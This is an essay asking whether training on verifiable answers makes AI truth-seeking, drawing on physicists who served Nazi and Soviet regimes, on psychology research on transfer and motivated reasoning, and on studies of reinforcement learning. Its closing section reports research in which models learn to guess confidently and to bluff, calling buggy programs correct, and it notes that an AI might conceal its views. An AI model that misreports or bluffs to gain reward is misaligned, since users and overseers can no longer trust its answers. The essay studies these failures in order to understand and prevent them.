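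Heisenberg also wasn't trapped in Germany in the way Musk had in mind. Valiunas, in *The New Atlantis*, points out that he had ample opportunity to find refuge abroad, and that American universities offered him posts as late as the summer of 1939. Cassidy thinks he stayed out of attachment to his country and because he believed that decent German science would survive if he could hold on. Heisenberg later recalled that his group had reversed a government slogan about using physics for warfare to "We must make use of warfare for physics." He was defending physics, though a more sympathetic review in *Physics World* may well be right that the regime, his students and even people in the German resistance saw his defence of modern physics as a form of opposition.

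### Three physicists who chose Nazism

Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark would have been better examples for Patel to use. Lenard won the Nobel Prize in 1905 for his work on cathode rays. Stark won it in 1919, partly for discovering that an electric field splits the lines in an atom's spectrum. Both publicly declared their support for Hitler in 1924, nine years before he took power. They led a movement called Deutsche Physik ("German physics"), which held that race shapes a scientist's work and rejected relativity as Jewish. Lenard wrote a four-volume textbook with that title, and Stark contributed to the SS newspaper's attack on Heisenberg. In *How 2 Pro-Nazi Nobelists Attacked Einstein's "Jewish Science"*, an excerpt in Scientific American from his history of the period, Philip Ball stresses that the attack on Einstein did not come from ignorant party ideologues or cranks.

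Lenard and Stark are a bigger problem for Musk's view than von Braun is. Nobody forced them to support the Nazis, and their politics affected their physics, a subject where experiments are supposed to correct people's mistakes. By the 1920s relativity had passed some striking tests, such as the measurement of bending starlight during the 1919 eclipse, but Lenard and Stark, two of the best experimenters in Germany, wouldn't accept it. So truth-seeking may fail to carry over from one part of physics to another, let alone from physics to politics.

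The movement as a whole did eventually suffer for its errors. Its supporters got Wilhelm Müller, an aerodynamics specialist rather than a theoretical physicist, appointed to the Munich chair that Heisenberg had hoped for. But their ideas produced little, and at a meeting in Munich in November 1940 their side conceded that special relativity rested on sound experiments. Premise 1, that reality punishes error in physics, is safer as a claim about a field over decades than about any one physicist.

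Pascual Jordan remained a sound physicist after he became a Nazi, but his skill in physics didn't improve his politics. In 1925 he worked out much of the mathematics of quantum mechanics with Heisenberg and Max Born. In 1933 he joined the Nazi Party and the SA, its paramilitary force. He then defended relativity and quantum theory in print against Deutsche Physik, partly by arguing that a powerful state needs modern physics.

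### Scientists who hid what they knew

Some Soviet physicists understood their government very well and worked for it anyway. Lev Landau, a theorist who later won a Nobel Prize, helped write a leaflet in April 1938 that accused Stalin of betraying the revolution and likened him to Hitler and Mussolini. The secret police arrested him within days and held him for a year, until the head of his institute, Pyotr Kapitsa, vouched for him. Landau went on to do calculations for the Soviet atomic and hydrogen bombs, and the state gave him prizes for it. His colleague Isaak Khalatnikov recalled that Landau gave up this work soon after Stalin died in 1953, saying he was no longer afraid.

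Kapitsa wrote Stalin dozens of letters, some very blunt. In 1945 he joined the committee in charge of the atomic bomb, and the next year he fell into disgrace. In *President of Stalin's Academy* (1996), Alexei Kojevnikov attributes his fall to a conflict with Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the project, over how to lead and organise it, though people sometimes remember it as a refusal to build the weapon.

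Kojevnikov's main subject is Sergei Vavilov, the physicist who was president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences from 1945 to 1951. His brother Nikolai, a geneticist, had starved to death in one of Stalin's prisons in 1943. Vavilov gave the speeches his position required, including one called "On Stalin's Scientific Genius", and quietly helped people in trouble. He passed on the order dismissing Kapitsa from his institute, but four years later privately asked another institute to take Kapitsa on. When the physicist Lev Polak came to him illegally after ten years in the camps, Vavilov asked whether Polak thought they were on opposite sides. Polak said, "Seems so," and Vavilov helped him find temporary work. Kojevnikov thinks Vavilov hid what he really thought for years and found it hard.

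Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, had to mislead his own team. Spies were supplying him with American and British research, and he couldn't tell his colleagues. He presented the material as suggestions in meetings and seminars, and his colleagues then did their own research on it, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) summary of work by the historian David Holloway. They could check whether the suggestions were correct but not where he had got them, so he could keep deceiving them while the project did good physics.

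### How physics escaped Lysenko's fate

Trofim Lysenko's rejection of genetics became compulsory in Soviet biology in August 1948, and he kept much of his power until 1964. The outcome had been in doubt that spring, when his critics were gaining ground with support from the party official who supervised science. Lysenko complained to Stalin, who took his side and edited his speech for a special session of the Agricultural Academy. Lysenko kept the preparations secret, so most of his opponents weren't there, and after the session nobody was free to reopen the question. Farming tests theories of heredity, but the results take years, and officials could blame a poor harvest on the weather or sabotage.

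Physicists at Moscow University, who had long resented the better-placed physicists of the Academy of Sciences, saw an opportunity and pressed for a national conference on physics in the style of Lysenko's session. A committee met 41 times in three months to rehearse it. Speakers searched their rivals' books for "idealism", a philosophical error in Soviet Marxism, and from late January they also attacked "cosmopolitans", which in practice mostly meant Jews. In its draft resolution, the committee accused Landau of grovelling to the West and Kapitsa of cosmopolitanism. The party's Secretariat had set the opening for 21 March 1949, and the committee reserved a hall for 600 people, but the conference did not open that day.

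The usual explanation is that the need for an atomic bomb saved Soviet physics. Landau joked that its survival was the first successful case of nuclear deterrence. In the usual story, Beria asks Kurchatov whether the Soviet Union should give up relativity and quantum mechanics as idealist. Kurchatov replies that the bomb depends on them, and Stalin calls off the conference. Holloway accepts this account in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), writing that the bomb "saved a small island of intellectual autonomy".

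Kojevnikov found "no documentary support for this nice story" and gives reasons to doubt it. The first Soviet bomb test was still five months away, so Kurchatov had not yet proved himself. Nobody could safely argue, even in private, that correct philosophy might harm correct physics. The party's Secretariat made the final decision, and nothing in the records shows that Beria or Stalin was involved. On 9 April the Secretariat approved a note in which the head of the propaganda department suggested postponing the conference but gave no new date. The conference never met. Kojevnikov suspects that Vavilov, who was apparently in the room on other business, helped bring about the postponement.

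His own account is also partly guesswork, and a private word with Beria might well have left no record. The evidence is better for a weaker claim, that work on the bomb protected individual physicists. Speakers on the committee left people in the project alone. The Independent's *Obituary: Yuli Khariton* describes Khariton, a leading bomb designer, as one of the few people who could ring Beria and tell him not to exile someone Khariton needed.

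The committee never accused quantum mechanics itself of anything, and Kojevnikov concludes that the conference would have changed who ran Soviet physics but would not have banned a theory. A year later, Stalin rejected linguistics' equivalent of Lysenkoism and restored the traditional theory, although this had no bearing on the bomb. Luck and political skill seem to have mattered at least as much as the need for correct answers. This weakens the popular story, which would suit Musk because in it even Stalin has to give way to physics.

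Following Lenin, Soviet Marxists left the specialized problems of physics to experts and reserved questions of interpretation for philosophers and politicians. Himmler advised Heisenberg to separate science from politics in a similar way. Both governments needed physicists to think clearly about physics but tried to stop them from applying that clear thinking to anything else.

### Four explanations for serving a regime

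Someone who is good at finding the truth might serve a murderous government for at least four reasons. These reasons weaken different premises of Musk's argument. One way to tell the reasons apart is to ask what would have made the person act differently.

| Explanation | What should change the person's conduct | Premise it damages |
|---|---|---|
| False belief: they misjudge the regime | better evidence | 3 (carry-over) |
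| Concealment: they judge it correctly and hide that | safety | 5 (saying so and acting on it) |
| Indifference: they never ask | having to look | 2 (a disposition, not only a skill) or 3 |
| Shared values: they know what it does and approve | different values | 4 (something true to find), or 3 if there is |

Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who did most to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, is a clear case of false belief. When Stalin died, Sakharov had been working on the weapon for almost five years, and he wrote to his wife that he was thinking about the great man's humanity. He changed his mind as he learned more, as we would expect if he had been mistaken about Stalin. Lev Landau seems instead to have hidden his views, because he stopped working on nuclear weapons when he felt safe.

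Heisenberg wrote to a friend in 1923 that he could never interest himself in politics, which he thought "a pure money business", according to an article in Physics World. Von Braun seems to have been indifferent to much of what the Nazis did. Neufeld found no sign that he was an antisemite, but thinks he averted his eyes from the persecution of German Jews because so much else about the regime suited him. That doesn't explain his conduct in the tunnels, where he saw what was happening and carried on. By then he may have been afraid, but he was also loyal to the army and wanted his rocket to fly. Later, when he no longer had that fear, he built missiles for the United States. This was a far better cause, but his readiness to switch suggests that he cared more about rockets than about who used them.

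Jordan is the most likely to have shared the Nazis' values. Others around von Braun probably did too, including close friends and subordinates whose enthusiasm for Nazism Neufeld has documented. According to Library of Social Science's *Wernher von Braun's "Rocket Team" and America's Military-Industrial Complex*, the most perceptive American reports of 1945 identified the team's "ideological toxicity". More facts would not necessarily have changed such people's minds. Either they failed to find the true answers to moral questions or didn't care about them, or no such answers exist and truth-seeking had no moral errors to correct.

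Developers who found an AI serving a bad cause would need to know which explanation applied. Broader training might fix a false belief, and tools for reading a model's internal activity might expose concealment. Neither would help if the model had an accurate understanding of its owner's goals and had the same goals itself.

### The dissidents

Landau's resignation supports Musk's reply that serving a system doesn't mean believing in it, and so does Sakharov's later life. In the late 1950s Sakharov estimated that the fallout from each megaton of nuclear tests would eventually harm or kill about 10,000 people. This calculation in his own field drew him into a moral question and then a political one. In 1964 he spoke in the Academy of Sciences against electing an ally of Lysenko's, and the members voted the candidate down. In 1968 he published an essay abroad calling for intellectual freedom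 and cooperation with the West, and the government took him off secret work. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975.

Other physicists spoke out. In 1955 a group of them, including Landau, backed a protest against Lysenko by about 300 scientists, although biology wasn't their subject. Yuri Orlov, who founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to monitor human rights, was a physicist, and so was Valentin Turchin, who led the Moscow branch of Amnesty International. This looks like the carry-over that Musk's argument needs, but it was slow. Sakharov helped design the largest bomb ever exploded, which the Soviet Union tested in 1961, years after he made his estimate.

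Since Musk claims only better odds, he and Patel could both be right. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 10,000 educated people openly opposes a dictatorship, and that ten in 10,000 physicists do. Physicists would then be ten times as likely to oppose it openly, which is what Musk would hope to find. But 9,990 of every 10,000 physicists would still keep quiet or help the regime, which is what worries Patel.

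Even a real difference of this kind might not come from physics. After the war, scientists were among the most privileged people in the Soviet Union, and those who built the bomb were especially hard to replace, so speaking out was less dangerous for them than for a schoolteacher. To attribute the difference to truth-seeking, one would have to compare physicists with people in other professions who had as much protection and as much to lose.

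### From people to machines

We can't use these biographies to estimate how often excellent physicists are also honest or have good political judgement, because Patel and Musk picked famous men to make a point. Counting the physicists who left Germany doesn't help much either, since the Nazis drove many of them out for being Jewish, whatever they thought of the regime.

The participants' own explanations are unreliable too. After the war, Heisenberg said he had visited the Danish physicist Niels Bohr in 1941 to ask whether physicists had the moral right to work on atomic energy. Cassidy found no evidence from the war years that this question particularly troubled him. He thinks Heisenberg more likely wanted to persuade Bohr that a German victory wouldn't be so bad, and to get him to discourage the Allies from building a bomb. Under Stalin, voicing heresy was dangerous even in private, so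 historians often can't tell who believed and who was pretending.

An AI also differs from these men in ways that could make physics shape its values more or less than it shaped theirs. Von Braun was a nationalist before he was an engineer, but a developer can choose how much of a model's training consists of problems with checkable answers, so physics might shape a model more deeply than it shaped him. On the other hand, language models first learn from human writing, which includes many excuses for serving bad governments. Models are also much easier to study. Historians cannot observe how von Braun would have acted in 1944 without the Gestapo, but researchers can put the same question to a model thousands of times, with and without a threat, and compare its answers.

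## Whether careful reasoning carries over between subjects in people

Since 1901, psychologists have tested whether learning one subject helps people in another, mostly by studying ordinary people rather than famous physicists. They have found that skills carry over less than most teachers hope, and that reasoning well does little to make people even-handed about politics.

### Transfer of learning

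In the nineteenth century, schools often justified Latin and geometry as exercise for the mind in general. Woodworth and Thorndike (1901), in *The influence of improvement in one mental function*, tested that idea on six people. They measured how well each person did one task, trained them in another, then measured the first again. People who practised judging the areas of rectangles, for example, got much better at it, but by Thorndike's later figures they improved only 44% as much on other shapes of the same size and 30% as much on larger rectangles. Woodworth and Thorndike concluded that practising one task improves another only where the two have identical elements, and that it can even make people worse at a similar task.

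Physics and politics share some elements, such as arithmetic and logic, so a physicist should read a table of crime statistics better than most people. A readiness to accept unwelcome results may be another shared element, but that is harder to tell because the theory has no rule for deciding what counts as one.

A century later, researchers were still arguing about whether "far transfer" (transfer between very different settings) happens at all. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blamed this on comparisons between studies that had little in common. They described nine dimensions on which transfer can vary. Six are about how far apart the two settings are in subject, place, time, purpose, social situation and medium. The other three are about what people carry over: how specific the skill is, what kind of improvement counts, and whether people have to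 notice for themselves that the skill applies. Barnett and Ceci think looking for one number to sum up far transfer is a mistake. By these measures, rocket design is far from immigration policy in subject, purpose and social situation, and an engineer thinking about immigration has to notice for herself that her skills apply.

The hardest part of carrying an idea from one subject to another is often noticing that it applies. In the early 1980s the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, and about 10% of people found it unaided. Others first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by splitting up his army and sending the parts along different roads. About 30% of them solved the problem without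 a hint, and about 75% did once the researchers told them that the story might help, so many had not noticed that it applied.

Later reviews have mostly found little evidence of far transfer. In 2019 Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and colleagues combined the results of earlier meta-analyses of memory training, music lessons, video games and similar programmes. People got better at tasks like the ones they had practised, but the effect on dissimilar tasks was about zero once the team corrected for placebo effects and for journals' preference for positive results. These programmes usually last weeks or months, though, so they are a weak guide to what a career in physics might do.

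### The same numbers about skin cream and guns

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested whether people who are good with numbers stay good with them when the subject is political. They gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from an imaginary study. Some saw a trial of a new cream for skin rashes:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
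|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

People who used the cream did worse than people who didn't. Of those who used it, 223 out of 298 got better, or 75%, compared with 107 out of 128, or 84%, of those who didn't. Seeing this requires comparing proportions, and most people's first impression is that the cream works, since 223 is the biggest number in the table.

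Other participants saw the same four numbers presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, with cities in place of patients and crime in place of rashes. The researchers swapped the column headings for half of each group, so the correct answer was sometimes that the ban reduced crime and sometimes that the ban increased it. Everyone took a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers.

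The most numerate Democrats and Republicans agreed least about the gun table, the opposite of what we would expect if political disagreement about facts came from poor reasoning. Highly numerate partisans (those with seven right answers on the test) were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their side than when it didn't. For less numerate partisans, with three right answers, the gap was 25 points. There was no such gap between the parties on the skin-cream table. Among the top tenth in numeracy, 75% read the skin-cream table correctly but only 57% read the gun table correctly.

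Kahan and colleagues argue that people do the hard calculation only when they dislike the easy answer. A numerate Democrat who glances at the table and sees that gun control seems to work will stop there. If it seems to fail, she checks the proportions and finds her mistake, which a less numerate Democrat can't do. The researchers call this behaviour rational in one sense, because one voter's opinion about guns has almost no effect on crime, but an opinion her group rejects can lose her friends.

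### Replications

This became a famous result, but its most striking part has not held up well. The 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the original evidence for it was not strong. Kahan and Peters found the effect again in a new sample, and so did a team in Australia. Several other teams did not, including one led by Emil Persson that ran a preregistered replication with 3,000 people. (Researchers preregister a study by publishing their plan of analysis in advance, which stops them from choosing the analysis that gives the best result.)

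Kahan had suggested that some replications failed because their samples were small or unrepresentative. To address this, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, ran a preregistered study of 2,355 people from a panel that represents the US population. They first checked with one of the original researchers that the panel was suitable. They used the original numbers and five topics, including guns, immigration and taxes. People were 9 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped them just as much when the answer was unwelcome. On gun control, the original topic, the more numerate half of the sample showed no clear bias.

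Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, also found no extra party bias among numerate people. They did find extra bias toward what each person already believed about the question, even for the skin cream. But this analysis was unplanned, and Stagnaro and colleagues had looked for the same pattern without finding it. Some evidence from outside the laboratory still supports Kahan. PsyPost's *Study finds coronavirus-related polarization is stronger among people higher in cognitive ability* describes a survey of 1,267 Americans in the first months of the pandemic. The survey can't rule out that people with higher cognitive ability simply followed their own party's news more closely.

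Most likely, party loyalty distorts people's reasoning somewhat, and numeracy neither increases nor reduces the distortion. This is better for Musk's argument than Kahan's original result, since mathematical skill does carry over to political data. But premise 3 (carry-over) is about the readiness to accept an unwelcome answer, which doesn't seem to come with that skill. The experiment is also an easier test of carry-over than most political questions would be, because the answer is in the table and the arithmetic is the same for guns as for rashes.

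Bias may be worse when the answer is harder to see. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, gave people a similar table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms increases support for extremism. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but putting the percentages in the table reduced it substantially. People mostly accepted an unwelcome answer when they could see it, which suggests that loyalty influences people most when evidence is hard to interpret or missing.

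### Bias towards one's own side

The psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak have studied this bias outside party politics. In one experiment, American students read about a car that was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in the other vehicle in a crash. About three-quarters of the students thought the United States should ban the car when it was German, but only about half thought Germany should ban it when it was American. Students with high scores on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, were as biased as the rest.

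In a 2013 review, Stanovich and colleagues concluded that intelligence has little or no relation to bias toward one's own side, although more intelligent people do better on many other tests of rational thinking. Toplak and Stanovich had also found that students who argued one-sidedly about one issue were no more likely than others to do so about another. If that is right, fairness to the other side is hardly a general trait, and a person could be fair about engines but not about abortion. But students who had spent longer at university were less one-sided, so some kinds of education may help.

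### Experts outside their fields

Another problem with expertise is that people who are rightly confident in one field may stay confident in another. The philosopher Ballantyne (2019) uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for cases where experts pass judgement in a field where they lack the evidence or the skills to interpret it. One of his examples, quoted in *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty*, is Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954 and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for disease. When medical researchers tested this and found that it didn't work as he had claimed, he accused them of fraud and careless science.

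Pauling also won the Nobel Peace Prize for campaigning against nuclear weapons tests, so leaving one's field isn't always a mistake. It is often unavoidable too. Judging the minimum wage, for example, requires economics, statistics and ethics, and nobody is an expert in all three. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers admit. They add that outsiders must also know whose opinions to take seriously, and how seriously. Pauling was skilled and had read the medical research, but he seems to have lacked this knowledge.

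A language model is trained on text from nearly every field, so it is less likely than Pauling to be missing the evidence. Success on problems with clear answers could still make it overconfident about other problems, as Pauling was.

### Engineers among violent extremists

Engineers get unusually good feedback from reality, but they are surprisingly common in some violent movements. For *Why are there so many engineers among Islamic radicals?*, the sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog compiled a list of 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. About 44% of those whose degree subject they could find had studied engineering, three or four times the share they expected. Hot Air's *Does engineering education breed terrorists?* (2016) reports a similar share among extremists who grew up in Western countries, with 32 engineers out of 71.

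In an interview with Good Authority, Gambetta and Hertog dispute two obvious explanations for why so many jihadists are engineers. One is that terrorists recruit engineers to build bombs. The other is that the first few recruits happened to be engineers and brought in their friends. Their best evidence against the first is probably that left-wing groups also needed bombs, yet their book *Engineers of jihad* reports that engineers are absent from left-wing extremism, where students of the humanities and social sciences are prominent.

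They also consider frustrated ambition, since engineering degrees in countries like Egypt were hard to get and often didn't lead to a suitable job. That can't easily explain the engineers who grew up in the West, so they also consider a personality trait called the "need for closure", a preference for order and a dislike of ambiguity. People with this trait may be drawn both to a subject with definite answers and to a movement that promises them.

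Gambetta and Hertog knew the degree subject of fewer than half of the 404, and news reports may be more likely to mention that a terrorist was an engineer than that he studied business. *Engineers of Jihad*, a critical review in Reading Religion, faults the book for avoiding the relationship of jihad to Islam, and so leaving out much of what these men believed. Violent extremists are so rare that we can infer almost nothing about a typical engineer even from four times the usual rate. And if the explanation is personality, engineering attracted these people rather than making them extremists. Still, the data are evidence against the idea that having one's designs tested for years reliably removes a desire for certainty in politics.

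### When training does carry over

The best evidence for Musk's side comes from the teaching of statistics. In 1986 Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett taught people the law of large numbers, which implies that small samples are less reliable than large ones. A short lesson improved their reasoning about everyday problems, including ones unlike the lesson's examples. The researchers also telephoned students from a statistics course and asked for their opinions about sports, without mentioning the course. One question was why baseball's best newcomer of the year usually does worse in his second season. A good statistical answer is that he was probably lucky in his first. Students called at the end of the course gave more statistical answers than those called at the start.

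Two years later Nisbett, Darrin Lehman and Richard Lempert compared graduate students in four subjects. Training in psychology and medicine greatly improved students' statistical reasoning about everyday life, and training in law improved a kind of logical reasoning. Training in chemistry, the subject closest to Musk's example, improved none of the kinds of reasoning they tested, probably because chemists can control their experiments so well that they get little practice with messy evidence. A later study of undergraduates found some gains from studying the natural sciences, though the social sciences improved statistical reasoning more.

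More recent studies also find some carry-over. Chesney, Shoots-Reinhard and Peters (2021) found in *The causal impact of objective numeracy on judgments* that practice in arithmetic made people's judgements of risk more consistent. In 2019 Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge reported on 290 business students who played a training game designed to reduce confirmation bias. In a course that seemed unrelated, the students also decided whether to enter a car in a race, in a case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Students who had already played the game were 29% less likely to choose the inferior option that confirmation bias would favour.

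Most of the successful programmes taught a principle explicitly and had people practise it on varied examples. Gick and Holyoak likewise found that people who compared two different stories with the same solution were more likely to think of it when they faced the tumour problem. *Teaching Transfer*, an article for educators, mocks the assumption that skills transfer without such teaching as the "Bo Peep" theory, after the nursery rhyme in which lost sheep come home if left alone. Teaching rocket engineering without teaching how to weigh evidence in other subjects would rely on that assumption.

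An incentive to be right reduces only some errors. Benjamin Enke, Uri Gneezy and colleagues offered some of 1,236 students in Nairobi more than a month's income for correct answers, in an experiment described in Marginal Revolution's *Do better incentives limit cognitive biases?* (2020). Students offered the money took about 40% longer over the problems but did only slightly better, if at all, mostly because they didn't know the method for solving them.

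Paying people for accuracy does more to reduce partisan errors. *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19* (Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which small rewards for accuracy reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions. In one, by John Bullock and colleagues, the gap fell by more than half. Many people apparently knew, or at least suspected, that their party's answer was wrong and gave it anyway when they weren't paid to be accurate. But payment also gives participants a reason to choose the answer they expect the researchers to mark as correct, even if they don't believe it.

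## What a reward for checked answers teaches a model

During training, a language model can earn a reward for an answer either by finding the truth or by guessing what the checker will accept. Premise 2 of Musk's argument is that training against reality instils a disposition to seek truth as well as skill at passing the check. The evidence so far supports the claim about skill much better than the claim about disposition.

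### Why guessing pays

Suppose a verifier gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 20% sure of an answer can expect 0.2 points from guessing and none from saying "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is a large part of why models still state falsehoods with confidence. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

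Their argument is mainly about the published tests that developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model that always guesses will beat an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. The same team repeated the criticism in a 2026 Nature paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The same is true of a training reward of 1 or 0, which RLVR usually offers. Such a reward pushes a model to be right more often, as Musk expects, but it gives no credit for indicating when an answer is probably wrong.

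Some school exams deal with this by deducting points for wrong answers. Let t be the confidence we want a model to have before it answers, and let a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. A model with confidence c can then expect

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is more than zero exactly when c is greater than t. If t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake), and the expected scores are:

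- at 20% confidence: 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2
- at 75% confidence: 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0
- at 90% confidence: 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6

Kalai and colleagues want each question to state its threshold, so that a model doesn't have to guess how cautious to be. But somebody still needs to know the right answer to deduct points, so this scoring can't be used directly on unverifiable claims.

### The hallucination tax

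Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether training on checked answers teaches models to guess. They started with about 40,000 competition maths problems and had another model make some unanswerable, for instance by deleting a fact. In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the solver has to find it from the average of the rest. With the words "starting with 1" deleted, the problem has no unique solution. A model trained only on answerable problems assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37, although its instructions were to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know.

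Shi and colleagues trained four small open models, and all four became less likely to admit ignorance. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and only 8% afterwards. The other three ended at 1% or less. The researchers call this loss the hallucination tax because it is a drawback of training that improves reasoning.

They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. This made a large difference to a related model, Qwen2.5-7B:

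| Test | Trained on answerable problems only | Trained with 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses unanswerable word problems | 1% | 81% |
| Refuses unanswerable competition problems | 1% | 73% |
| Refuses unanswerable factual questions | 1% | 94% |
| Solves school maths problems | 90% | 88% |
| Solves 2023 competition problems | 55% | 47% |

The smallest model hardly improved with 10% and needed 30% to 50%. The others needed only a small share to fix the problem, which suggests that it came largely from what the developers had chosen to reward.

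The results on factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, are the most interesting, because the models had practised saying "I don't know" only on maths. Their honesty may have carried over, so that they recognised unanswerable questions in a new subject, or they may simply have become reluctant to answer factual questions at all. We can't tell which, because all the answerable questions in the study were mathematical.

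Later work has found the same loss of caution in larger models. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) counted how many factual questions each model left unanswered. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492, while a reasoning model of the same family and size, trained by reinforcement learning, left 63. On the questions that both attempted, each was right about 17% of the time. But reinforcement learning isn't the only kind of training that makes models answer when they shouldn't. A third model of that size, which had only imitated the written reasoning of a stronger model, left 76 questions unanswered.

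DeepSeek's models did better. DeepSeek-R1, the company's reasoning model, left 81 questions unanswered, compared with 480 for the earlier DeepSeek-V3, but it was more accurate on the questions both attempted (34.6% against 27.5%). Its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and how often it was right, was also lower (0.32 against 0.50). Tu and colleagues conclude that the tax is neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR.

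*CARE-RFT* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation for the damage. The usual reward applies to a whole answer, so if a model reaches the right result through a faulty step, training reinforces that step too. On a small model, unrestricted reinforcement learning raised the score on a maths test from 41% to 61%. But the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from about 49% to 35%, and its calibration error roughly doubled. A penalty for drifting from the original model prevented most of this harm but also removed about half the gain in maths. Li and colleagues report that their own method, which uses a looser penalty, keeps both the gain in maths and the original calibration.

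### When a bluff pays better than a proof

A model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, but a reward can also teach it to give a false answer when it could have found the true one. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study cases where a checker can confirm one verdict but not the other. If a model says a program is buggy and gives an input on which the program fails, a test can confirm this. If the model says the program is correct, no number of tests will prove it right, since the next input might fail. Similarly, an explosion shows that a rocket had a flaw, but a successful flight doesn't rule one out.

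The developer has to reward the answer "correct", or the model will learn to call every program buggy. So the model gets a reward of b for answering "correct", which isn't checked, and r for answering "buggy" with an input that makes the program fail. On a buggy program, the model can bluff by answering "correct" and always get b, or it can try to prove the bug by finding such an input and get r if it succeeds. If it succeeds a fraction p of the time, trying earns pr on average.

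The training method in these experiments samples a group of n answers to the same question and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. If k of the answers are bluffs and the other n − k are attempts, the expected average is

m = [k × b + (n − k) × pr] / n.

Subtracting m from the value of each kind of answer gives its expected advantage:

- a bluff: b − m = (n − k)/n × (b − pr)
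- an attempt: pr − m = k/n × (pr − b)

So in any group that contains both attempts and bluffs, training favours the attempts if pr is greater than b, and honesty should survive. If pr is less than b, training favours the bluffs.

If p = 0.7, r = 1 and b = 0.8, then pr/b = 0.875, which is below the threshold. In a group with four bluffs and four attempts, the expected average reward is 0.75, so a bluff scores 0.05 above the average and an attempt is expected to score 0.05 below it. Over many such groups, the model learns to call buggy programs correct, even though it could prove the bug seven times in ten. The developer could prevent this by cutting b below 0.7 or raising r above about 1.14.

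Bottman and Oblomkov tested the threshold in seven set-ups: four on logic puzzles, two on Python programs and one on school maths. They counted honesty as collapsed if the model gave the honest verdict in at most 20% of the cases where bluffing was possible, and no run with pr/b above 1 ended that way. In the maths set-up, the model could safely say "I don't know" but lost points for a wrong answer, as Kalai and colleagues propose. There the threshold is a penalty of p/(1 − p), or about 2.3 for a model that is right 70% of the time. In two runs with a much heavier penalty, the model ended up declining to answer almost every problem, including ones it could have solved, which shows that a penalty for errors can teach a model to claim ignorance falsely.

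The simple threshold leaves out the programs that really are correct. Training rightly rewards "correct" on those, but this also makes the model more likely to say it about buggy programs. Allowing for this, a training step makes the model more honest about buggy programs only if

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (W_o × c) / (W_t × b).

Here p̃ is the success rate, weighted towards buggy programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. W_o measures how much the model's verdict on the same program varies when the program is correct, and W_t measures this for buggy programs. On a correct program, c is how much larger the reward is for the right verdict than for the wrong one. The last term, s, is how far an update on one kind of program shifts the verdict on the other. Once the model almost always gives the same verdict on each correct program, W_o is close to zero and only the simple threshold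 is left.

In the Python set-ups, 1 + κ started at about 2.1. Runs with pr/b at 1.25 were below that, so their honesty fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training ended. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained one model only on buggy programs, honesty did not drop, but within 30 steps the model was calling every correct program buggy.

Honesty can also survive slightly below the threshold, because p changes during training. A checker rewards only proofs that work, so the model gets better at finding them. The outcome depends on whether proofs improve faster than bluffs spread. In four runs on logic puzzles at pr/b = 0.95, honesty fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85% as p rose from 0.77 to about 0.86. For comparison, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded the honest verdict at random, with the same average reward at the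 start. Below the threshold, honesty collapsed in all nine lottery runs but survived in five of the nine matching runs with the checker.

This is good evidence for part of premise 2. The two rewards were worth the same at the start, but only the one that depended on whether the proofs worked taught the models a skill, and in some runs that skill rescued their honesty. But the rescue works only for a narrow range of starting values, which Bottman and Oblomkov put at about 0.92 to 0.95 for the main puzzle model. A model that started at 0.875, as in the example above, would probably have gone on bluffing.

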